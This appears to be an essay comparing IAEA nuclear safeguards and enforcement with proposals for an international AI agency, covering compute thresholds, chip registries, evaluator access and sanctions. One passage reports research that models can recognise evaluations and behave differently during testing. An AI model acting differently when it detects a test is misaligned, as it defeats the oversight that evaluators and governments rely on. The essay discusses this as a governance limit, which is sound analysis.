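The limits of measurement are a separate problem, and they exist even where a state is completely open. They are most serious at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Suppose that such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. At the end of the year the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

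*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the balance would be zero. In practice, the plutonium moves through the plant as solutions and powders, some of it sticks to pipes and tanks, and every instrument has an error. If the errors together amount to 1% of the year's throughput, the balance has a standard deviation of 80 kg, so it will often be tens of kilograms away from zero even when nobody has taken any plutonium.

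Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap justifies an alarm. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), they have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a real loss of 132 kg would set it off only half the time, since the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level, so the smallest loss that inspectors would reliably detect is 3.29 standard deviations (usually rounded to 3.3), or about 264 kg.

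The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The plant could lose 33 times that amount before its accounts would reliably reveal the loss. If 8 kg went missing, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

Lowering the alarm level would not solve this. Inspectors would detect smaller losses, but they would also accuse honest operators more often. They can also draw up the balance every month, when the throughput is about 667 kg. The same calculation then gives a threshold of 22 kg, which is a large improvement but still nearly three significant quantities. An instrument that reads slightly low in January may also do so in February, so the errors may not cancel out over the year.

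Containment and surveillance help because they don't depend on the size of the discrepancy. Cameras cover the places where material could leave, radiation detectors cover the exits, and a seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it. An 8 kg loss that the accounts would miss may still appear as an unexplained movement. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. But these measures can't establish how much material is in a tank, and if a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure everything it covered. Their detection probability is also less well defined than the 95% in the accounting example. Confidence in a large plant depends on both accounting and these measures, so it is harder to express as a number.

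The criticism is therefore correct for large plants that handle plutonium in bulk, which few countries have. The problem at these plants is physical, so no founding text could remove it. The criticism applies much less to an ordinary power reactor, where the plutonium is inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count one by one. AI chips are also separate objects, and each can carry a serial number. Inspectors could count them almost exactly, but governments are not worried about the number of chips.

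### What an AI inspector would count

Material accounting works because removing plutonium from a plant leaves less behind. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and an inventory of models would not reveal the theft. An inventory of chips would, because a stolen chip is no longer there to be counted. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) mentions proposals for an agency that would monitor advanced AI hardware and check that its owners use it safely, much as the IAEA monitors uranium.

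Training compute is usually proposed as the unit of account. It is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and can be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month.

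Belfield explains why governments have used this figure. They would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Developers do, however, have to plan the amount of compute beforehand, and more compute has generally produced more capable models, so a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP can indicate which runs deserve scrutiny before they start.

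He responds to critics who call AI intangible software by arguing that training, unlike the finished model, is a physical process. He compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, which inspectors can monitor while it happens. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies.

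Under his plan, data centres would report how they use their chips. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing, which would protect commercial secrets. Inspectors might later visit to check the chips for tampering.

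Compute is a much less stable unit than kilograms of plutonium, though. The IAEA has used 8 kg for decades because the amount a bomb requires depends on physics, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency triples every year, it would improve 27-fold in three years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need about 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the month-long run that took 100,000 chips would take about 3,700.

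A regulator would then have to decide what the threshold is for. Belfield expects it to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That makes sense if the aim is to examine the most capable models first, because the largest runs will probably still produce them. If the aim is to watch everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall, and inspectors have to cover more and smaller data centres each year. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Compute monitoring would probably give governments a few years' warning before a dangerous capability became widespread, but it would not control that capability permanently.

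Rost argues that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI capabilities "have no equivalent". This objection is separate from the one about intangible software, and Belfield, writing in 2024, does not answer it. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test does not prove that the ability is absent, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. He adds that an inspector can measure uranium without being as capable as the plant's engineers, but an evaluator must be as capable as the model to judge its abilities.

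The last claim is too strong. Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, and an evaluator who could not break into a simulated company network can still see that a model has done so. The comparison also overstates what the IAEA can do, because it cannot prove a negative either. Its conclusion that a state has no hidden programme means that a wide search found no sign of one, and before 1991 the search in Iraq was too narrow. But nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for, because there are only a few practical ways to make weapons material and each uses recognisable equipment. Nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a general-purpose model might be able to do.

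Belfield and Rost can therefore both be right. An inspector could establish that a company used 10²⁶ FLOP and still know little about what the resulting model can do. Counting chips can identify the models that need testing, but the test results will be less certain than a measurement of uranium.

Krawec avoids the general argument about an "IAEA for AI" and examines the agency's tools one at a time. She matches 24 of them to possible AI versions and considers how hard each would be technically, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could exist. She discusses three in detail:

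| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's obligations | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents, outside audits and the results of adversarial tests | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

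Independent researchers could build the database without permission, while a compulsory hardware list requires an authority that does not yet exist. Krawec rates how soon each tool could be ready, not how much it would detect, and the tools that could be ready soonest seem likely to detect the least. At the IAEA, public information is useful mainly because analysts can compare it with declarations and inspection results. With only an AI database, analysts would have few declarations to compare it with. The database would still be worth building because it is cheap and could help inspectors decide where to look, but the hardware list is closer to the accounting that nuclear safeguards rely on.

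Even a complete hardware list would not give AI inspectors a substitute for environmental sampling, which detects particles that an enrichment plant leaves behind. Inspectors would depend on the operator's own records of finished computations, on outside evidence such as electricity use, and on access to the model itself.

### Access by permission

Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded government evaluator of frontier models, has no legal right to this access. It tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. Rost points out that no legislation created the institute and it can't compel a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to inform Parliament or the public.

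In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without first giving it to the institute. It was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

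The White House request was not a legal ban, but the companies had reason to take it seriously. Business Standard noted that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. How much access the institute lost is less clear. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, British ministers never confirmed a wider loss, and nobody has shown that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request.

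On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its restriction. Reuters relayed the report but received no immediate response from the administration or the two companies (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

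In December the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. It called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This supports part of Rost's argument, because when a model passes the hardest available test, evaluators learn only the minimum it can do.

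Other countries could not simply have relied on American testing in the meantime. The US government's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026)). Even if its tests are excellent, a foreign government cannot judge them while the results are secret.

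IAEA inspectors also depend on consent, but a state with a full safeguards agreement gives it once and is then bound by it. If the state later shuts the inspectors out, the Board can act on the refusal alone. The British institute needs the developer's consent for each new model, and in practice it also needs the US government not to object. Its position is more like that of IAEA inspectors in the five nuclear-weapon states, where the government chooses what inspectors see.

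An agreement between an AI agency and the companies would not be enough, since a company may give way when its government asks it to withhold a model. The countries where the developers are based would have to accept the obligation themselves. The agreement would have to specify how much access evaluators get and when it begins, because a test after release comes too late to prevent harm. Belfield thinks evaluators may need a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Because the weights are enough to run a copy of the model, governments have good reason to worry about letting them leave the country. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's machines, much as IAEA inspectors analyse samples in a laboratory at the Rokkasho plant.

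## What happens after an agency finds a violation

When a state with a full safeguards agreement shuts out inspectors, the IAEA's Board can declare the state in breach, but the agency cannot force it to let them back in. North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites in 1993 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran has kept inspectors out of its most important nuclear facilities since June 2025. People who say the IAEA has failed are usually thinking of cases like these.

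### Article XII.C of the Statute

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the response to a violation. Following *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, one can divide it into steps:

1. Inspectors report the violation to the Director General, through the deputy in charge of safeguards.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance.
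4. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation immediately.
5. The Board reports the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The Board can take the last three steps together or one after another, and the Statute sets no deadline. The Board found North Korea in breach and reported it on the same day, but in Iran's latest case it waited almost 15 months between the finding and the report.

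If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the agency has a few sanctions of its own:

- The Board can reduce or stop the agency's aid to the state.
- The Board can demand the return of material and equipment that the agency or its members supplied.
- The General Conference can suspend the state's rights as a member, on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority.

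In *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions*, Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat conclude that there are practically no formal sanctions beyond those in the IAEA's Statute. Those sanctions hurt only a state that wants the agency's help or values its membership. Reporting the violation to all governments may matter more, because each can then decide to stop selling the state nuclear equipment.

Anything stronger has to come from the Security Council, which can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. They cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting.

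### North Korea

North Korea accepted full safeguards in 1992. Within months, inspectors' measurements didn't match the plutonium it had declared and, according to an IAEA fact sheet, suggested that it had more. The inspectors asked to visit two sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste, because analyzing the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had separated. North Korea refused, saying that the buildings were military.

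In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, demanded a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows in addition to routine ones. North Korea refused again. The Board endorsed the demand on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council voted 13 to none on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to an account published by the United Nations. The resolution urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and to comply but imposed no sanctions.

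The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly removed the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon in a way that, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, prevented inspectors from working out the reactor's history. On 10 June the Board used one of its own sanctions and suspended all aid except medical projects. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

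Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution demanding their return (published by the Acronym Institute). Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

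The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no penalty. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council voted unanimously for sanctions, more than 13 years after the Board's first finding.

IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declaration in 1992. Enforcement then failed, partly because China opposed sanctions and partly because of the treaty's design. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw at three months' notice, even while it is under investigation. An AI treaty could close this gap by keeping chips that a country bought under the treaty subject to inspection after the country withdraws.

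### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicised two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a settlement. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. This time the permanent members agreed to act. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, cooperate with inspectors and ratify the Additional Protocol, and imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran did not comply with most of these demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

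Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept wider inspections, and other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, and enriching it to 60% is most of the work of reaching that level.

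On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for a different reason. Iran had failed since 2019 to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran formally suspended cooperation with the agency in July. That autumn, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors could return to the damaged sites, but the inspectors have not returned.

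UN sanctions did return, in September 2025, because of an unusual clause in the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that new resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint. Iran, Russia and China deny that the complaint had any legal effect, as Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reported.

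A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June, an interim agreement between the United States and Iran was under discussion. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the agreement required access for inspectors, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). The Board demanded information and access on 10 June and finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September.

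| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds non-compliance | 22–1–12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Council | 27–3–5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Board finds non-compliance | 19–3–11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Board demands information and access | 21–3–10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Board reports Iran to the Council | 23–3–8 |
| 17 September 2026 | Council votes on extending the monitoring of sanctions | 11–2–2 (vetoed) |
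| 27 October 2026 | Council votes on holding a meeting about Iran | 11–2–2 (passed) |

Russia and China were the only Council members to vote against in both decisions. In September they vetoed a US draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, as Massoud reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The October vote was procedural, so they could not veto it and the meeting went ahead, according to Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026). Grossi used the meeting to appeal for access. Further penalties are unlikely because Russia and China also dispute the legal basis of the Board's referral, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

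In mid-November Grossi said that the only recent inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*). He could not establish where the enriched uranium was or what had happened to it. Iran now makes the inspectors' return conditional on a wider political settlement, while Grossi wants to start with technical steps, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*.

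### The charge that the agency helped to justify an attack

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has accused the IAEA of providing political cover for military action. In a letter to Board members' governments before the June 2026 vote, he pointed out that the 2025 attacks had begun less than 24 hours after the Board's finding. Iran had made a similar complaint when it suspended cooperation, accusing the agency of siding with Western powers and justifying Israel's strikes (Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año sin*). Its deputy foreign minister has since suggested that inspectors want to see the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons worked.

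During the strikes of June 2025, Grossi said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. He has also rejected the charge that he applies a double standard to Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so has not accepted the obligations that Iran has. Iran complained that he ignores its cooperation, and he replied that the cooperation he needs does not exist.

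The June 2025 resolution, as quoted in the Saudi Gazette, supports part of his answer. The Board concluded that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This means that evidence was missing, not that Iran was building a bomb. The vote on 12 June also could not have caused an air campaign that must have taken months to prepare. But Israel may have chosen the date of its attack with the vote in mind, and many people would have understood the finding as an accusation.

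Iran's argument is stronger against the Board than against the inspectors. The United States, one of the four governments that proposed the September 2026 resolution, was at war with Iran at the time. An AI agency's governing board would have a similar problem if the United States or China could propose a finding against the other. The agency could reduce the problem by publishing the inspectors' evidence separately from the board's decision and by stating clearly whether the inspectors found a violation or were unable to check. A government could still use a finding as a pretext, however it was worded. A state that fears this has a reason to refuse inspection even if it has nothing to hide. Inspection could also reveal a data centre's location and weak points, which would be useful to an attacker.

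### Whether the IAEA has failed

The claim that the IAEA has failed combines two complaints, that it misses violations and that it cannot stop those it finds. The Board's earlier referrals under Article XII.C allow a rough test of each. Vajiram & Ravi's *IAEA Declares Iran Non-Compliant* lists six of them:

| State and year | How the violation came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections that the Security Council ordered after the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
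| Romania, 1992 | A new government disclosed its predecessor's secret work | The government cooperated |
| North Korea, 1993 | Routine inspectors found a discrepancy | It tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya admitted its programme after talks with the United States and Britain | It gave up the programme |
| Iran, 2006 | An exile group publicised undeclared sites | Sanctions, a deal and renewed conflict |
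| Syria, 2011 | Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 | The Council took no action |

Only one of the six cases began with a routine inspection. In the others, the first sign came from a war, an exile group, a foreign government or the state itself, although IAEA inspectors often established the details afterwards. The first complaint therefore has some merit, especially for the years before the Additional Protocol.

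The agency's record on enforcement looks no better. Iraq had just lost a war when the agency found it in violation, and Romania and Libya had already decided to cooperate. When a government resisted and had the support of a permanent member of the Security Council, a finding alone did not change its course. But the agency never had the power to compel such a state, so this second complaint is really about the Security Council and the governments that gave its permanent members a veto.

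Belfield replies to critics that the IAEA has, by most assessments, been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. The numbers partly support this view. More than 180 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has left and built a bomb. Safeguards apply to nearly all the rest, and the Board has found only a few in breach. But many states under safeguards have so little nuclear material that inspectors seldom visit.

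That record cannot show how much of the restraint is due to the IAEA. Most of these countries never tried to build a bomb, so even an agency that did nothing would have had a good record with them. Some rely on the United States for protection, and others could not have bought the equipment because suppliers restrict exports.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing countries with similar alliances and access to foreign technology before and after they accepted stronger inspections. This is easier because states adopted the Additional Protocol in different years. If suspicious activity became less common after adoption while the other conditions stayed the same, the agency would deserve some credit. But a government that plans to cheat will put off signing, so simply comparing states that have adopted the protocol with those that haven't would exaggerate its effect.

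Government archives might provide better evidence. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to give up nuclear weapons work. If records showed that their leaders feared inspectors mainly because Washington would learn the results, then inspection and the alliance worked together. A neutral country such as Switzerland, which also once had a nuclear weapons programme, would be a better test of inspection alone, since it had no ally that could threaten to withdraw protection.

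The methods violators choose can also show whether inspections deter them. Iraq chose to enrich uranium in secret rather than use its declared reactor fuel, which suggests that inspections made the fuel too risky to use. But after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to use it, so the deterrent lasted only until Iraq's leaders thought they had little left to lose.

This evidence would help the founders of an AI agency decide where to spend money, though it would not settle what the agency could achieve. If nuclear restraint came mostly from alliances and export controls, the founders should worry more about who will act on inspectors' findings than about how many inspectors they have.

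### Ways to enforce rules on AI

An AI agency would first need a finding. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks a close copy of the IAEA unlikely for that reason. He told Lenta.ru, for *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be technically almost impossible. More limited rules, such as reporting the largest training runs, are easier to check. If an agency did find a violation of such a rule, the penalty could come from several places:

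| Arrangement | Penalty | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council | Binding international sanctions | Any of the five permanent members |
| Jurisdictional certification | Loss of access to other countries' markets | Large importers that refuse to apply the ban |
| Secure Chips Agreement | No further supply of advanced chips | The countries that make the chips or the equipment for them |
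| National regulation | Fines, or a halt to training or release | The government concerned |
| White House accord | None in law | Any company that stops keeping its promises |

#### The Security Council

An AI agency that referred violations to the Security Council would repeat the IAEA's weakness in its most serious form, because the United States and China host most frontier developers and each could veto any penalty against itself. Referral could restrain a smaller country with an unreported data centre, but only if no permanent member wanted to protect it.

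The Council's October meeting on Iran suggests a more modest use. Eleven members put Iran on the agenda over the objections of two permanent members. The Call's sponsors want an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The institution's founding text could make such a meeting automatic or let a majority call it. Neither the United States nor China could then prevent the discussion, although either could stay away.

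Founders could also settle the penalties before anyone knows which country will face them. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses generic Council resolutions that would apply to any state the IAEA found in breach. In one version, the Council would automatically order wider access for inspectors when the agency asked for it. The clause in the 2015 Iran resolution worked similarly and did bring the sanctions back. A year later, however, the dispute over the sanctions' validity and the vetoed US draft left their monitoring in doubt. Russia had already used its veto in March 2024 to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. A penalty agreed in advance therefore needs staff and money that do not depend on a later vote. Even with that support, the approach has a limit, because the permanent members gave up the protection of their veto only in a case against Iran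 and would be much less willing to do so in a case against themselves.

#### Jurisdictional certification

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in 2023, in which an International AI Organisation would certify a country's regulation of civilian AI and leave the inspection of companies to that country. Other members would ban imports of AI products, and of goods that depend on AI, from countries without a certificate. The proposal is modelled on the international aviation and shipping organisations and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. Belfield regards it as the closest substantive proposal to his own.

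Certification would avoid the Security Council's veto and require far fewer international inspectors than an IAEA for AI. It could also influence companies in countries that had not joined, since American developers earn much of their revenue abroad. But importing countries would have to be willing to enforce it. If the EU and the other signatories of the Call banned uncertified American models, their own businesses would lose some of the best systems available, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or restrictions on chips. Customs officers also could not block the models that several Chinese developers publish for anyone to download.

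The Financial Action Task Force has had similar difficulty with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not add Russia to its blacklist, which that year consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The task force decides by consensus, so a country with enough allies can avoid being blacklisted. An AI certifier would need a rule that excludes the country under review, and probably its closest allies, from the decision. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. Certification would be most useful for countries with some AI industry but no dominant developer, since they need access to foreign markets and buyers there can more easily do without their products.

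#### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield would penalize violations by restricting the supply of chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the rules of his proposed International AI Agency. The idea comes from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. The agency would determine which countries complied, and the exporting countries would refuse such sales to the others. The exporters could reconsider if a country later complied.

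The penalty would be effective because companies cannot easily stockpile chips. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer with no new supply falls behind within a few years. The agreement also needs only a few participants, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield proposes starting with a registry of individual chips and then adding random audits. Six companies could supply most of the reports for the registry. Later chips might need a regularly renewed digital permit to keep working, so a smuggled batch could be switched off.

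The first weakness is evasion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. A training run that takes a month on 100,000 such chips would take about 19 months on 5,300. One network of this size could not supply a frontier developer, but it could supply a company that wanted to run or modify existing models. Gomes adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a highly capable model in January 2025 despite export controls. Belfield accepts that controls encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and domestic chip production, but he thinks China is years, if not decades, from an independent supply.

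The agreement would bind the two leading countries, China and the United States, very unequally. Belfield expects China to remain outside the agency at first, so it would still face export controls, which could be relaxed if it accepted verified rules. This gives China a reason to accept them, but a weaker one each year as its own chips improve. Other countries would have little leverage over the United States. Gomes cites an estimate that it has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, compared with about 15% for China, and American companies design most of the chips. Taiwan could in theory stop making chips for an American company that broke the rules, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines that chipmakers need, but both depend on the United States for their security and would be unlikely to do so. In practice, the United States could block the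 agreement or exempt itself, much as it can at the Security Council.

Cutting off a country's chip supply is also a slow penalty, because the country keeps the chips already in its data centres and can finish the training run that caused the dispute. The digital permits would act faster, but they would let whoever controlled them shut down another country's computers. Few governments would accept that from an agency, and even fewer from the United States.

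#### National regulators

National regulators are the only bodies in the table that can stop a training run without another country's help. Belfield suggests that a government could halt a company's unreported runs, penalise the company and bar it from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. It could also require tests before release. These rules would fully bind American and Chinese developers at home, but either government could weaken them for fear of falling behind the other, and no foreign country could prevent it.

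One country's law can still affect companies elsewhere. *International AI Institutions* describes this as a separate approach to global governance, in which rules spread abroad from a large market or from a country that controls part of the chip supply. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act, wherever the provider is based. But a company can avoid the Act by not selling in Europe, and the Act does not cover a model that its developer uses only in its own laboratories in California.

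If the United States or China broke the limits, the most credible penalty would probably be for the other to stop observing them. Arms control treaties between rivals have usually relied on this threat. Both governments would put the limits into national law, and an agency would give each of them evidence about the other's compliance. This penalty doesn't require a court or the Security Council. It works only while both governments consider an unrestricted race worse than the limits, and a false accusation could end the arrangement as easily as a real violation.

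#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 contains none of these penalties. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

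The most important American developers have already accepted the accord, which gives it one advantage over the international designs. But it doesn't apply to Chinese companies, and it gives foreign governments no right to see an audit or challenge its result. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company decides what to do about it, perhaps under pressure from the White House. Congress could change this by writing the same commitments into law, requiring auditors to report serious faults to a regulator, and giving that regulator the power to stop a release. Other countries would still depend on the American regulator's judgement unless an agreement entitled them to see the evidence.

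## How member governments put pressure on an agency

A government that wants to avoid a finding can put pressure on the agency beforehand. It can lobby other members for votes, withhold its dues, try to replace the agency's head or threaten to leave. Critics call the result politicisation, but governments use the same word for almost any decision they dislike. A testable definition has to be narrower. Politicisation occurs when an agency's decision follows members' interests, contrary to its own rules or evidence.

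Some political acts that affect an agency fall outside this definition. In September 2026 a UN travel ban kept Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, from attending the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna. Iran's ambassador called this further politicisation of the agency, but the IAEA had not made the decision. A UN sanctions committee had refused Austria's request for an exemption after the United States objected, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026).

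### Seats and votes

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members with the most advanced nuclear technology. The Statute also lists eight world regions, and the Board adds the most advanced member from each region that has none of those ten. In practice, this brings the total to 13. A designation lasts a year, but the largest nuclear states are designated every year, so in effect they have permanent seats. The 22 elected members serve for two years, and their seats are divided among the regions.

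Because the article names no countries, a rising nuclear power can earn a seat without an amendment. Changing the number of seats is much harder. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but two-thirds of all members must ratify the change, and it has still not come into force.

Most questions before the IAEA's Board need only a simple majority, so a government that wants a resolution has to win over the undecided members. In July 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade, a deal that required Congress to change American law. That September India voted for the Board's non-compliance finding against Iran. Before the next vote, in early 2006, the US ambassador in Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that the deal would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India's government denied any link and voted to report Iran to the Security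 Council. The pressure was open, but the evidence supported the finding whatever India's reasons were, because inspectors had documented years of concealed nuclear work in Iran.

The Board's treatment of South Korea fits the definition better. In 2004 South Korea, a close ally of the United States, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, and had earlier separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the agency, later argued that it should have. Defenders of the decision point out that the quantities were minute, that the experiments had stopped and that South Korea had cooperated, whereas Iran had built a large programme and obstructed inspectors. Those are good reasons for a milder response, but they don't show that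 South Korea had kept its agreement, and the Board could have found a breach without imposing a penalty.

### Flat budgets and late payments

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 totals €442.1 million. The budget follows a policy of zero nominal growth, so it does not rise with inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year under this policy, the agency could buy about 14% less after five years.

John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads, and John Carlson explain how this policy began in The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Since the 1960s the main Western contributors have consulted one another, as the Geneva Group, to restrain the costs of international organisations. In the 1980s they began to insist on zero growth after inflation, and later on zero nominal growth. Some governments then offered voluntary money for the programmes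 they considered vital. This gives rich members more say over the agency's priorities, because all members vote on the regular budget but a donor decides alone how to use its voluntary contribution.

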